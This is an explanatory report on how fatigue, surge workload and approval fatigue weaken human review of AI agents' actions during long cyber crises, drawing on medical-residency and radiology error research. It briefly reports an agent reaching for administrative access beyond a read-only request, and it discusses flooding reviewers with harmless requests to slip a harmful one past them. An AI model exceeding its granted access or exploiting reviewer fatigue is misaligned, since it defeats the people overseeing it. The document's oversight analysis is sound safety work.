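# Fatigue and surge load as limits on human oversight of AI during crises

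## What reviewers of AI actions do, and what a crisis changes

AI agents are AI systems that carry out tasks in many steps by running commands, changing files and operating other software. One safeguard is human approval, in which a person, the reviewer, must approve or refuse an action the agent proposes before it takes effect. The *Security Autonomy Matrix*, a guide to using AI in security work, puts this arrangement at level 2 of a scale that runs from level 0, where a person does all the work, to level 4, where the AI acts alone and people audit it afterwards. Laws such as the European Union's AI Act call for human oversight of high-risk systems, but Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that an overseer's presence does not make the oversight reliable.

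In a long emergency, reviewers sleep less and receive more requests, so an organisation may be less able to rely on their approval as a safeguard. Estimating how much less requires more than studies of AI agents, because most research on fatigue at work concerns clinicians and equipment operators who had no AI to supervise.

### One request among hundreds

Suppose an intruder has got into a hospital group's network, and the security team is using an AI agent to respond. The agent can read logs and trace the intruder's path on its own, but it has to wait for a person to approve other steps. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with partner agencies in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, recommends human approval wherever an error would have serious consequences, such as for system resets, outbound network traffic and the deletion of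 critical records.

*SENTINEL-RL* (2026) describes a security agent built this way. The agent gathers information freely, but takes reversible steps, such as quarantining an inbox, only after a second AI agent has checked the reasoning. Top-tier commands run only after a human analyst clicks an approval button. Escalation means sending a proposed action to a person instead of letting it run or blocking it automatically.

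The hospital's reviewer sees only the request "wipe and reinstall server db-04", a one-line reason and two buttons. The reviewer has approved thirty reinstalls that night, all harmless. But db-04 holds the pharmacy's medication records, and its last backup failed. The request doesn't include the backup's status, so the reviewer has to know it already or look it up.

Real requests can be just as opaque. Approval prompts usually display a command and leave out its effects, as *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) points out. The command "python3 setup.py" looks routine, yet approving it lets whatever code is in that script run. Sometimes the problem is only visible to someone who remembers the original task. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a case inside the company in which someone asked an agent to set up read-only access to billing, and the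 agent reached for a role with full administrative control. (An automated check stopped it.)

Approving actions is therefore a different job from checking finished work such as code, which a programmer can reread the next day. The reviewer has to predict what a command will do to a live system. According to Mitchell and colleagues, this requires understanding the agent's goals, its plan, what it has already done and what could go wrong next. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) reviews earlier research on permission prompts, which found that displaying a request does not ensure that people understand it, and that people pay less attention to warnings as they are repeated.

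### Four conditions that pass for tiredness

If the reviewer approves the db-04 request at four in the morning, colleagues will probably attribute it to tiredness. That word can refer to at least four conditions, which have different remedies.

Fatigue is a reduced capacity to perform, caused by lost sleep, long hours awake or working at night. An extended shift (24 hours or more) combines all three. The remedy is sleep, and although a break or a lighter queue may make the night more bearable, neither replaces it.

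Time on task is how long a person has been doing the same task, or how many items they have handled, without a break. Someone who slept nine hours can still be three hours into an unbroken session. Psychologists use the term vigilance decrement for a fall in the detection of rare signals as time on task grows. A break or a period of different work helps.

Workload is the number and difficulty of items that one person must handle in a given time. If 300 requests arrive during an eight-hour shift, the reviewer has 96 seconds for each. If 1,200 arrive, the reviewer has 24 seconds for each, which may be too short for even a rested person to check a server's backups. Surge load is workload that stays well above what the staffing was planned for, over days or weeks. The only way to relieve it is to give each person fewer items, by adding reviewers or reducing escalations.

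Approval fatigue is approving by habit after many similar requests, such as thirty harmless reinstalls in a row. It can happen even to a well-rested person with plenty of time. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described becoming less careful over time and clicking through familiar prompts. The remedy is to reduce the repetition. For example, an agent could finish a logical unit of work and present the related changes together, one of the measures Mitchell and colleagues propose.

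In practice these conditions coincide, and the practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* blamed time pressure, fatigue and information overload together. The distinctions still matter for staffing, because adding a second reviewer to the night shift halves each person's queue but does not relieve the fatigue of working at night.

A reviewer with none of these conditions can also let db-04 through because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when other evidence shows it is wrong. For example, the reviewer's own dashboard might show the backup failure, but the reviewer goes along with the agent because its stated reason sounds confident. *TechDispatch #2/2025* (EDPS, 2025), a briefing from the European Union's data protection supervisor, cites an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with AI suggestions. Their accuracy fell significantly when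 the suggestion was wrong, even among experienced radiologists. The briefing also cites aviation research suggesting that time pressure can make the bias worse.

### Counting what reviewers catch

Reviewers can be judged by their catch rate and their number of false alarms. The catch rate is the share of harmful actions or real errors that the reviewer stops. A false alarm is a harmless action that the reviewer refuses or that an automatic filter sends for review. The table shows results for four hypothetical reviewers who each receive 1,000 requests, 10 of them harmful. For simplicity, it counts only refusals as false alarms.

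| Reviewer | Harmful actions refused, of 10 (catch rate) | Harmless actions refused, of 990 | Approval rate | Ability (d′) | Threshold (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 9 (90%) | 11 | 98.0% | 3.6 | 0.5 |
| Careless | 1 (10%) | 19 | 98.0% | 0.8 | 1.7 |
| Same ability as the careful reviewer, higher threshold | 7 (70%) | 1 | 99.2% | 3.6 | 1.3 |
| Less ability, same threshold as the careful reviewer | 7 (70%) | 66 | 92.7% | 2.0 | 0.5 |

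The careful and the careless reviewer both approve 98% of requests, though the careful one stops nine harmful actions and the careless one stops only one. When harmful requests are this rare, even a perfect reviewer would approve 99%, one percentage point less than someone who approved everything without reading it.

So a high approval rate proves little by itself. Anthropic reports a 97% approval rate for permission prompts in its coding agent, but thinks most of those prompts were probably for safe commands. A rising rate is also ambiguous. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents, and found that the approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8% while written comments declined. They think habit under a growing workload is the best explanation. But they had no direct measure of the code's quality, so they could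 not rule out that the agents had improved and the reviewers had reasonably come to trust them.

In live work, nobody has a full list of the requests that were really harmful. One way around this is to place a request known to be harmful, called a planted test case, among the real ones and measure whether reviewers catch it.

The last two rows of the table show why the catch rate is not enough either. Both reviewers miss three harmful actions in ten, for different reasons. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) treats the monitoring of AI systems as a signal detection task, a standard way in psychology of separating how well people can tell two things apart from how readily they say yes. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, give the usual formulas:

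d′ = Z(H) − Z(F)

c = −½ [Z(H) + Z(F)]

For approvals, H is the catch rate and F is the share of harmless actions refused. Z converts a proportion into a distance from the center of a bell curve, in standard deviations. The quantity d′ measures how well a reviewer tells harmful actions from harmless ones, and zero means guessing. The quantity c measures the decision threshold, or how much suspicion a reviewer needs before refusing. For the careful reviewer, H is 0.90 and F is 11/990, or about 0.011, so Z(H) is 1.28, Z(F) is −2.29, d′ is 3.57 and c is 0.50.

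The reviewer in the third row distinguishes harmful from harmless actions as well as the careful one but refuses only when suspicion is strong. This reviewer rarely stops harmless actions but lets some harmful ones through. In the fourth row the threshold is unchanged but the ability has dropped, so the reviewer misses the same three harmful actions and also refuses 66 harmless ones. A manager could reasonably respond to a moved threshold with new instructions or different incentives. The fourth reviewer instead needs sleep, time or better information, because stricter instructions would catch more harmful actions only by stopping many more harmless ones.

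Benk and Miller show that a person's decision threshold can move without anyone noticing. They asked 290 people to judge whether a given theme was present in a set of 16 words, and gave some of them recommendations from an AI that was right 70% of the time. Overall accuracy and d′ did not differ significantly between the groups, but people who saw recommendations accepted a theme on less evidence than those who didn't. People who knew more about the task shifted just as much. A reviewer whose threshold for accepting AI actions fell in the same way would need more suspicion before refusing one. The size of the shift may well be different for live commands, which have stakes that a word puzzle lacks.

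### How a crisis differs from a busy day

A reviewer can go home and sleep after a busy day, but a crisis can last much longer. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) divides a long period of raised threat into an acute phase and a protracted one, in which an organisation has to keep its defences up for as long as the extra risk lasts, as Business Wales' *Avoiding staff burnout during an extended cyber threat* summarises it. Severe incidents can mean longer hours and fewer breaks, and recovery often takes much longer than people first estimate, according to NCSC's *Managing staff welfare* (2022).

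In autumn 2026, for example, attackers using AI tools caused a surge of break-ins that the security industry named "Black October". In a Reuters survey of 16 incident response, technology and insurance firms, most reported dramatic increases in breaches, and many put the rise at between 30 and 100 per cent (BNN Bloomberg, *Overwhelmed cyber firms turn away hack victims as AI-powered attacks surge*, 2026). *The humans burning out on AI's cyber frontlines* (Sabin, 2026) reports that some defenders expect the fight to last 12 to 18 months. *Security companies are turning away would-be clients because they lack the capacity* (Kobie, 2026) adds that not every firm agrees that the industry is struggling to keep up. These articles describe caseloads and exhaustion among people who respond to attacks, but none of them measures how often anyone approved a harmful action.

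The cases in a crisis are also unfamiliar. One threat intelligence team told Sabin that it had spent days sorting through hundreds of purported exploits for newly discovered flaws, and that many of the exploits did not work. Reviewers learn what a normal request looks like during ordinary weeks, and that knowledge is probably less useful when a request involves a flaw discovered only days earlier. Drills may not make up for this. The NCSC warns that staff who have only practised can behave in unexpected ways under the pressure of a real incident.

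Delay also helps an intruder, who keeps working while a request to cut off an infected server sits in the queue. In *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026), one security analyst considered automated responses too risky, while another considered slowness the greater danger, since an administrator can unlock a wrongly locked account the next day.

Let D be the loss from stopping a harmless action and L the loss from letting a harmful one through. To minimize expected loss, a reviewer should refuse an action when its probability of harm is above a threshold of D/(D + L). If L is 100 times D, the threshold is about 1%. If a crisis makes delay ten times as damaging and leaves L unchanged, the threshold rises to about 9%. A reviewer who then approves a request with a 5% chance of harm, which they would have refused before the crisis, has not become worse at the job, although they will catch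 a smaller share of harmful actions. In many emergencies L rises too, and if D and L rise in proportion, the threshold should stay the same.

Finally, relief staff are scarce because a crisis that hits one organisation often hits others at the same time. Palo Alto Networks, a large security company, told Sabin that even its subcontractors were at full capacity, and that investigations one consultant could once handle now took teams of five to 20. The head of Sygnia, an Israeli response firm, told Reuters that the firm had turned away as many victims on 29 October as it had from January to June.

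When an organisation can't hire more people, giving more of the work to AI agents also gives its short-handed team more requests to approve, unless the organisation cuts the number of escalations. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) calls AI agents a potential "force multiplier" for defenders, but in the same notice tells organisations to keep human approval for high-impact actions.

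## Three positions on relying on human approval in an emergency

An organisation that runs short of rested reviewers can try to keep them rested, trust them to cope, or send them fewer requests. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, writing about AI agents, would limit reviewers' hours and workload. Christopher Landrigan and Charles Czeisler of Harvard Medical School would do the same for doctors. The investigators of two large trials of doctors' working hours think that trained people cope well with long shifts and that rigid limits cause harm too. Anthropic and Emre Turan, an independent researcher, would leave routine approvals to automated checks and have people make only a few important decisions.

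### Protect the reviewers

Mitchell and colleagues think someone has to judge an agent's actions while it works. Developers can't test every sequence of actions in advance, because an agent's purpose is to handle tasks that nobody has spelled out step by step. Checking the finished output misses some errors, and by then the agent may have done something irreversible.

Overseeing an automated system wears away the abilities the job requires, which Mitchell and colleagues sum up as "oversight degrades the overseer". Bainbridge described this in 1983 as an "irony of automation", because operators get less practice as a machine does more, but still have to step in when it fails. A security analyst who has spent months approving an agent's log searches may have become slow at reading logs.

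Mitchell and colleagues also worry about what agents learn from approvals. Developers often treat a user's approval as a sign that the agent did well. If tired reviewers approve whatever comes with a fluent explanation, training on those approvals could reward fluent explanations over correct actions, and the agent would become harder to review. They present this loop as a risk and do not claim to have observed it.

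Mitchell and colleagues would organise the job around human limits. They would enforce breaks, move people between tasks and split long watches among several reviewers. They would also plant test cases in the queue, and a reviewer who missed one could get a break, a different task or retraining. These measures don't rely on reviewers noticing their own fatigue, so they should keep working as judgement gets worse. Mitchell and colleagues would also drop productivity targets that reward fast approval. They concede that tracking reviewers this closely is workplace surveillance, and that managers could use the data against reviewers.

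One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they adapted to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent asks for permission to act partway through a plan that the user has to keep in mind. They also expect agents to change faster than people can adjust.

Landrigan and Czeisler, who write about residents (doctors in training), base their case on the biology of sleep. In 2011 the Accreditation Council for Graduate Medical Education (ACGME), which accredits American training programmes, limited first-year residents to 16 consecutive hours but let more senior ones work up to 28, reasoning that most of the evidence came from first-year residents. Czeisler, Weaver and colleagues (2023), in *Extended work hours increase risk of harm*, reject the idea that a year of experience overcomes fatigue. If they are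 right, and the point carries over to people who review AI, seniority is no reason to let an analyst work through a second night.

A long emergency may be especially bad because it combines two kinds of sleep loss. In *US public opinion regarding proposed limits on resident physician work hours* (2010), Blum, Raiszadeh, Landrigan, Czeisler and colleagues write that a night without sleep does more damage, especially at night, to someone who has already slept too little for weeks. They also argue from consent, since the public bears the risk of a tired doctor's mistakes. Of the 1,200 Americans they surveyed, 80% would want a different doctor if theirs had been working for more than 24 hours. This shows what patients want but doesn't measure how dangerous the doctor is.

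Czeisler and colleagues would end extended shifts and limit weekly hours, but they do not think this is enough, because doing the same work in fewer hours makes those hours busier. They also want clerks to take over paperwork, extra clinicians to pick up patients, and better procedures for handing patients over. To pay for this, they would attach conditions to the $10–12 billion that Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, already gives teaching hospitals each year for training. Hospitals could phase in these changes over years, whereas a security team in the second week of a crisis has to find extra people at once.

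### Trust trained professionals to hold up

The FIRST trial, in surgical residents, and the iCOMPARE trial, in internal medicine residents, randomly assigned training programmes to standard shift limits or more flexible schedules. The investigators consider the results for patients reassuring.

Asch, Bilimoria and Desai (2017), in *Resident Duty Hours and Medical Education Policy*, accept that sleep deprivation causes errors and that doctors are as susceptible as anyone else. But they doubt that a rule shortening shifts makes patients safer once its other effects are counted.

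Shift length mainly affects the number of handovers. Karl Bilimoria, who led FIRST, argues in Northwestern University's *Longer Shifts for Surgical Residents are Safe for Patients* (2016) that a handover at a bad moment can lose critical information, for example when a rule sends a surgeon home while a patient is still unstable. David Asch, who led iCOMPARE, describes the trade-off in Newswise's *Rules Allowing Longer Shifts for First-Year Doctors Signal a New Approach*, where he says patients want neither a sleep-deprived doctor nor one who doesn't know them.

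Limiting hours may also fail to give people rest. Asch and colleagues relay the critics' point that a rule can regulate work but not sleep, and that squeezing the same work into fewer hours may itself be tiring. People can also make up some lost sleep before and after a long shift. In the American Board of Surgery's *Patient Care and Safety are Top Priorities for Residents*, the leaders of FIRST also appeal to professional judgement, describing residents as selective about when they stay late and saying they do so mostly to benefit patients or their own training.

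*Delinking resident duty hours from patient safety*, which is not part of either trial, adds to the case by separating errors without clinical consequences from harmful errors and deaths. A tired doctor might do worse on a laboratory test, or even write a wrong order, without harming a patient. Asch thinks that rules about working hours should have to pass the kind of large trial that regulators demand of a new drug, measured by patient outcomes.

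"Flexible" schedules in the iCOMPARE and FIRST trials still had limits. *Development of the individualised Comparative Effectiveness of Models Optimizing Patient Safety* (Shea, Silber and colleagues, 2018) lists three rules that iCOMPARE kept for everyone: an average of at most 80 hours a week, one day off in seven, and overnight duty in the hospital no more than every third night. FIRST kept the same three. In the American Board of Surgery's *Results of FIRST Trial Study on Resident Work Hours Announced*, Bilimoria says that residents with flexible schedules rearranged their hours without working more.

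These researchers all wrote about doctors, so applying their view to people who approve AI actions is an inference. It is most plausible where a reviewer has built up knowledge of the incident. In the earlier example, a reviewer who has been on duty since the evening may remember that the backup of db-04 failed, while a rested replacement will know only if someone wrote it down. If the requests are mostly unrelated, the replacement is at much less of a disadvantage.

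Findings about medical residents' hours may not apply to people who approve an AI's actions in a crisis. Hospitals have supervisors and colleagues who may catch a resident's mistake before it harms anyone, but a command to wipe a server runs as soon as it is approved. The iCOMPARE investigators also defend rearranging hours under a weekly cap, while a crisis tends to add hours. Even within medicine, Jeffrey Silber, who led iCOMPARE's patient-safety work, said in the interview *Flexible Medical Resident Duty Hours Did Not Pose Risks To Patients* (2019) that researchers still need to work out the best shift length for each kind of workplace.

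### Automate the routine approvals

Anthropic argues that permission prompts overburden people. A developer using its coding agent may face dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day, often in the middle of other work, and many developers seem to click through them by reflex. The same users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval, compared with 3% of requests for individual permissions. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people examine some kinds of decision more carefully. It may be right, but users can also reject a plan because it isn't what they wanted, and such rejections are weak evidence that they would spot a dangerous one.

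Many people also turn the prompts off. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips them, and 62% of users have at some point used that mode or told the tool to stop asking about shell commands. Without an automated check, these users would often have no check.

Anthropic's "auto mode" sends each action to a classifier, an AI system that tries to block anything irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. After a block, the agent looks for a safer route or asks the user. Manual approval returns after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. Anthropic supports this approach with an experiment in which the classifier stopped far more dangerous commands than paid testers did, though the company sells the product and so has an interest in the result. It still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves, which would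 surely include wiping a hospital's medication server.

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, gives a more general reason to escalate less. Each escalation uses up attention that a later one may need. An automated guard that sends its reviewer five hundred actions a day may therefore be less safe than one that sends five, even though a person looks at more of what the agent does. By the three-hundredth harmless request, approval fatigue may have set in, and the reviewer may let through a harmful action late in the queue. An attacker could exploit this by flooding the reviewer with harmless requests before sending a harmful one. Turan assumed this loss of attention in a simulation and did not measure it in people.

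A hypothetical example shows what the argument depends on. Suppose 10 of 1,000 requests are harmful. An overloaded reviewer who sees all of them catches half the harmful ones, so five get stopped. Now suppose an automated check forwards only 100 requests, including eight of the harmful ones, and lets the rest run. With more time for each, the reviewer catches 90% of those eight, or about seven. In general, filtering stops more harm when

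s × h(few) > h(many)

where s is the share of harmful actions that the check forwards, and h is the reviewer's catch rate with few or many requests. In the example, 0.8 × 0.9 is 0.72, which beats 0.5. But if breaks and extra staff raised the catch rate on the full queue to 80%, reviewing everything would stop eight harmful actions and the filter would be the worse choice. The formula leaves out harmful actions that the check blocks by itself, which would count in its favour.

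### What the three positions share

None of these people thinks a reviewer's capacity is unlimited. According to Penn Medicine, Mathias Basner, who led the sleep research in iCOMPARE, believes hospitals must mitigate the acute sleep loss from night work. The ACGME used the trials to defend longer shifts, but ACGME (2019) reports that its president had demanded strict compliance with the maximum hours. Both sides of the medical dispute also consider handovers risky, which is why Czeisler and colleagues want better handover procedures alongside shorter shifts.

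The positions agree more about AI agents than the headings above might suggest. Mitchell and colleagues favour automated checks for anything that doesn't require judgement, to save people's attention for decisions that do. Turan argues for protecting reviewers, "not automating them away", and thinks operators should be able to take back any category of decision they delegate. An organisation with enough time and money could filter its requests, rotate its reviewers and let an experienced analyst stay an extra hour to finish a delicate job, but in a crisis it probably has to choose which to do first.

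### The questions that divide them

The choice depends largely on six questions that evidence could answer.

- **Do lost sleep, long shifts and night work raise error rates?** Everyone accepts that they do to some extent. Landrigan and Czeisler's case needs the increase to include serious errors, while the trial investigators can accept more slips if few of them reach patients.
- **Do shorter shifts reduce errors?** They might not, even if tiredness is dangerous, because extra handovers and compressed work could cancel the gain.
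- **Does accuracy fall within a single session?** If it does, a well-slept reviewer still needs breaks, and limits on shift length won't be enough.
- **What happens when the number of cases surges?** Turan's argument requires the catch rate to fall as requests pile up. Reviewers might instead keep their accuracy and slow down, in which case the cost is delay.
- **How much do people catch when they approve AI actions?** If even rested reviewers with plenty of time miss most harmful actions, protecting their sleep preserves very little. This is the question on which evidence about doctors helps least.
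- **Can staffing keep up?** Breaks and rotation need spare people who know the systems. If a crisis leaves none, an organisation has to lengthen shifts, escalate less or let the queue grow, whatever it would have preferred.

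## Do lost sleep, long shifts and night work raise error rates?

Lost sleep, long shifts and night work all seem to raise error rates, but how much depends heavily on the task and on what researchers count as an error. The best evidence from real work comes from studies of doctors. None of the studies below measured people approving an AI's actions, so it also matters which abilities suffer, and laboratory experiments help show this.

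### How hours awake and the body clock combine

Alertness depends on two processes. The need for sleep builds up while a person is awake, and only sleep reduces it. The body clock also raises and lowers alertness over each 24 hours, with the lowest point in the early morning. *Applying mathematical models to predict resident physician performance and alertness* (Klerman, Beckett and Landrigan, 2016) uses a model that combines both processes to compare doctors' work schedules.

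A reviewer who gets up at 7 a.m. and works through the night has been awake for 22 hours by 5 a.m. and is close to the body clock's low point, so time awake and the body clock are both reducing their alertness. By 11 a.m. they may feel better because the body clock is raising their alertness again, but they have been awake for 28 hours and need sleep more than they did at 5 a.m.

*Effect of Reducing Interns' Work Hours on Serious Medical Errors* (Landrigan, Rothschild and colleagues, 2004) cites an experiment in which one night without sleep impaired people about as much as a blood alcohol level of 0.10%. A 24-hour shift also seems worse than an ordinary night shift. In *Sleep, Well-Being, and Cognition in Medical Interns*, 73 interns (first-year doctors in training) took a ten-minute reaction test three times after a full night's sleep and three times after a night on duty. They did worse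 after night duty, and the drop was larger for interns on 24-hour shifts than for those on 12-hour nights.

Tired people judge their own impairment poorly. Someone whose attention lapses for a few seconds may not know that they missed anything, and sleep-deprived people can overestimate how well they understand a situation. They can also easily mistake the morning rise in alertness from the body clock for recovery. Someone reviewing AI actions may get little feedback to correct these misjudgments, because harmful and harmless commands look much alike on the approval screen and the error shows only when something breaks. Asking reviewers whether they feel fit to continue is therefore a weak safeguard.

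### Interns in intensive care

Landrigan's experiment is the best-known test of whether long shifts cause errors in real work. It ran from July 2002 to June 2003 in two intensive care units at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. The researchers randomly assigned each intern to work a traditional schedule in one unit and a new schedule in the other.

On the traditional schedule, three interns each stayed overnight every third night and were scheduled to work up to 34 hours in a row. The new schedule added a fourth intern and split each of these shifts between a day intern and a night intern. It limited scheduled work to about 16 consecutive hours, let interns sleep in the afternoon before a night on duty, and included an hour of overlap for handing over patients.

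Physicians followed the interns day and night for 5,888 hours. To find further errors, nurses searched patients' charts, and the researchers used staff reports and a computerised monitor. Two other doctors then rated each incident without knowing which schedule the intern had been working. They counted an error as serious if it harmed a patient or had substantial potential to do so. The table shows the rates per 1,000 patient-days, with the number of errors in brackets. A patient-day is one patient in the unit for one day.

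| Serious errors by interns | Traditional schedule | New schedule |
|---|---|---|
| All | 136.0 (176) | 100.1 (91) |
| Medication errors | 99.7 (129) | 82.5 (75) |
| Diagnostic errors | 18.6 (24) | 3.3 (3) |
| Procedural errors | 8.5 (11) | 6.6 (6) |
| Intercepted before reaching the patient | 70.3 (91) | 55.0 (50) |
| Reached the patient without detectable harm | 44.8 (58) | 28.6 (26) |
| Caused preventable harm | 20.9 (27) | 16.5 (15) |

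Interns made 36% more serious errors on the traditional schedule. The gap was widest for diagnostic errors, at 5.6 times the rate, but this compares only 24 errors with three, so the true ratio could be much smaller or larger. The differences in procedural errors and in preventable harm could easily be due to chance. The study was so small that it had only an 11% chance of detecting a 25% difference in the harm that interns caused.

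*Delinking resident duty hours from patient safety* focuses on harm, pointing out that the overall rate of preventable harm in the two units, counting errors by all staff, was practically the same on both schedules (38.6 and 38.5 per 1,000 patient-days). This is a reasonable objection to citing the experiment as proof that shorter shifts save patients. It applies less to AI approvals, where there may be no colleagues to catch mistakes. In the experiment, colleagues intercepted about half of the interns' serious errors, including a tenfold overdose that a nurse noticed in time. Without such colleagues, the number of errors a person makes is more informative than the number that get past everyone else.

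The experiment has other weaknesses. It took place in a single hospital, and the physicians who followed the interns knew which schedule they were watching, so they may have looked harder for errors on the long shifts. The new schedule also shortened the interns' shifts, cut their weekly hours and gave them an extra colleague all at once. Landrigan and colleagues did check whether the interns' errors had moved to other staff, and found no sign of it. Later and larger trials, including FIRST and iCOMPARE, address whether the benefit holds in other hospitals.

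A companion study supports the idea that sleep explains at least part of the difference. In *Effect of Reducing Interns' Weekly Work Hours on Sleep and Attentional Failures* (2004), Lockley, Cronin and colleagues monitored 20 interns on both schedules. On the new schedule, the interns worked an average of 65.4 hours a week instead of 84.9 and slept 5.8 more hours a week. Physiological recordings showed that their rate of attentional failures during nights on duty was less than half the rate on the old schedule.

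These are averages, and people differ. *Delinking resident duty hours from patient safety* notes that four of the 20 interns seemed less alert on the shorter shifts, and that the interns slept only about 20 minutes more for each hour cut from their working week. An organisation that shortens its reviewers' shifts in a crisis should probably not assume they will spend most of the extra time asleep.

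### Errors that doctors blame on tiredness

In *Impact of Extended-Duration Shifts on Medical Errors, Adverse Events, and Attentional Failures*, Barger, Ayas and colleagues (2006) looked for the same effect across the United States. They surveyed 2,737 interns online and collected 17,003 monthly reports. In each report, an intern said how many extended shifts they had worked that month and whether they had made a significant medical error because of tiredness. They compared each intern's months with one another, so stable differences between interns, such as carefulness or choice of specialty, could not explain the result.

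Interns reported at least one fatigue-related error in 3.8% of months without extended shifts, 9.8% of months with one to four, and 16% of months with five or more. In the within-person comparison, the odds of reporting such an error were 3.5 times as high with one to four extended shifts and 7.5 times as high with five or more. Reports of fatigue-related errors that harmed a patient also rose, from 0.2% of months to 1.1% and 1.6%.

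The weak point is the question, which asked interns whether they thought tiredness or lack of sleep had led them into a significant error. Suppose an intern makes one significant error every month, but blames tiredness in months with long shifts and distraction in other months. The survey would show a sharp rise in fatigue-related errors although the total never changed. Szklo-Coxe (2006) similarly warns in *Are Residents' Extended Shifts Associated With Adverse Events?* that the wording may have led interns to blame fatigue too readily and so inflated the association.

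Relabelling probably doesn't account for the whole effect. The survey also asked about errors with other causes, which gives a partial check. If interns had only been relabelling their errors, these other errors should have become rarer in months with long shifts, but the odds of reporting one were 1.05 times as high with one to four extended shifts and 1.4 times as high with five or more.

Longer hours also give people more opportunities to make mistakes. Interns worked about 79 hours a week in months with five or more extended shifts, 43% more than the roughly 56 hours they worked in months with none. The extra hours could account for the rise in errors with causes other than fatigue, but they are far too few to explain a 7.5-fold rise in the odds of a fatigue-related error. Quieter placements in the months without long shifts might explain some of the gap, although the result was similar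 when Barger and colleagues looked only at months on hospital wards. On balance, the survey is good evidence that errors increase with long shifts, but its estimate of the size of the increase is unreliable.

### Radiologists reading scans at night

Reading scans is more like approving AI actions than treating patients is. A radiologist works through a queue of scans, many of them normal, and has to notice the few that need action. Another radiologist can also check the same scan later, which makes errors easier to count.

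Hanna, Lamoureux and colleagues (2018), in *Effect of Shift, Schedule, and Volume on Interpretive Accuracy*, studied 2,922,377 examinations that radiologists read remotely for a single company. Later checks found 4,294 major discrepancies, or 0.15%. Errors were more common late in a shift than early and peaked between the tenth and twelfth hours, even though all the radiologists were fully qualified. Shifts with errors were also busier, and a long, busy shift gives more chances for error, so fatigue may explain only part of the pattern.

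*Radiologists Make More Errors Interpreting Off-Hours Body CT Studies during Overnight Assignments* (2020) compares day and night error rates at one hospital, where 32 fellows (qualified radiologists in further specialist training) read 10,090 CT scans of the abdomen and pelvis outside normal hours. Senior doctors reviewed every scan within ten hours and counted any mistake that affected the patient's care. The fellows made such errors in 44 of 2,195 scans (2.0%) by day and 240 of 7,895 (3.0%) at night. The error rate was higher in the second half of night assignments than in the first. About two thirds of the fellows did worse at night.

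Zhou, Hanna and colleagues (2023), in *Daytime, evening, and overnight*, used a much larger set of 5,883,980 imaging studies from an American teleradiology company. They compared each preliminary report with the ordering hospital's final report, and separated common study types from advanced ones. The table gives the absolute rates for the CT comparison and for major discrepancies in Zhou and colleagues' data.

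| Comparison | Error rate by day, or earlier | Error rate at night, or later | Extra errors per 10,000 scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Body CT, day against night | 2.0% | 3.0% | about 100 |
| Body CT, first against second half of a night assignment | 2.5% | 3.7% | about 120 |
| Common studies, daytime against overnight | 0.13% | 0.14% | about 1 |
| Advanced studies, daytime against overnight | 0.15% | 0.23% | about 8 |

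Error rates rise by roughly half at night for both the CT scans and the advanced studies, even though their underlying rates are more than ten times apart. Much of that gap probably comes from how each team found and defined errors. For common studies, the error rate is only slightly higher at night, at 0.14% compared with 0.13% in the daytime. Zhou and colleagues report a relative risk of 0.57 for daytime compared with overnight, which would mean that daytime work almost halved the risk, but the raw rates give a ratio of about 0.93. Statistical adjustment might explain the mismatch, but the raw rates are a safer guide to how many extra errors occurred.

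Errors at night seem to rise most on harder scans, and Zhou and colleagues suggest reserving advanced imaging studies for the daytime where possible. If the same is true of requests from an AI, a team could let its night reviewers handle familiar actions and hold complicated ones until morning. In a cyberattack, however, complicated requests often can't wait.

A 3% error rate per scan does not mean that radiologists catch 97% of problems, because many scans contain no problem to miss. A count of discrepancies can also mix missed findings with false alarms, so it can't show whether tired radiologists became worse at telling normal from abnormal or only changed their decision threshold. If missed harmful AI actions also rose by half at night, a reviewer who misses 10% of them by day would miss about 15%. This is a rough guess, because nobody has shown that the same ratio applies to AI oversight.

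Patients who need a scan at 3 a.m. may also be harder to diagnose than those who come in by day. A separate test by Hanna's group avoids this problem. AuntMinnie's *Night shifts take a toll on radiologist performance* reports that radiologists read 20 bone X-rays when rested and again after an overnight shift, and their diagnoses were worse when they were tired. Senior radiologists did somewhat better than trainees in both conditions, but the difference could have been due to chance. This is consistent with Czeisler's view that experience does not overcome fatigue.

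### Accidents by hour of shift and successive night

Studies of shift workers across industries cover many more kinds of job, but they mostly measure injuries and accidents. These are an imperfect proxy for bad decisions, because a tired warehouse worker can get hurt through slow reactions or weak muscles, which matter little for someone clicking an approval button.

*Updating the "Risk Index"* pools 29 studies of workplace injuries. Injury risk was 36% higher on night shifts than on morning shifts. It also rose over successive nights, and by the fourth was 36% higher than on the first. Within a shift, the risk rose substantially after the ninth hour, and shifts of more than 12 hours carried a 34% higher risk.

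Other reviews agree that very long shifts raise accident risk but disagree about how much. *Shift and night work and long working hours* reports that the risk is twice as high at around 12 hours of work as at eight. In *Safety incidents associated with extended working hours*, Matre, Skogstad and colleagues found only a 24% increase for people working more than 12 hours a day, and no clear increase for those working more than eight. They also rated the certainty of the evidence as low. It seems fairly safe to conclude that a 14-hour shift is riskier than an eight-hour one, but the evidence that risk jumps at any particular hour is weak.

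The effect of successive nights matters in a crisis that lasts weeks, but the findings conflict. *Characteristics of working hours and the risk of occupational injuries* compares the hours that more than 18,000 injured hospital employees worked before their injury with their own hours at another time. The risk of injury was higher in the shift after a night shift, but it did not grow with the number of nights worked in the previous week. Hanna and colleagues found more reading errors after more consecutive days of work, but that trend could have been due to chance.

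People who always work at night may fare better, because their body clocks can partly adjust. A security team that moves its day staff onto nights when an attack begins would benefit little from this. Even for permanent arrangements, *Permanent night work and risk of injuries* (Nabe-Nielsen, Aagaard and colleagues, 2026) describes the best way to organise night work as still under debate.

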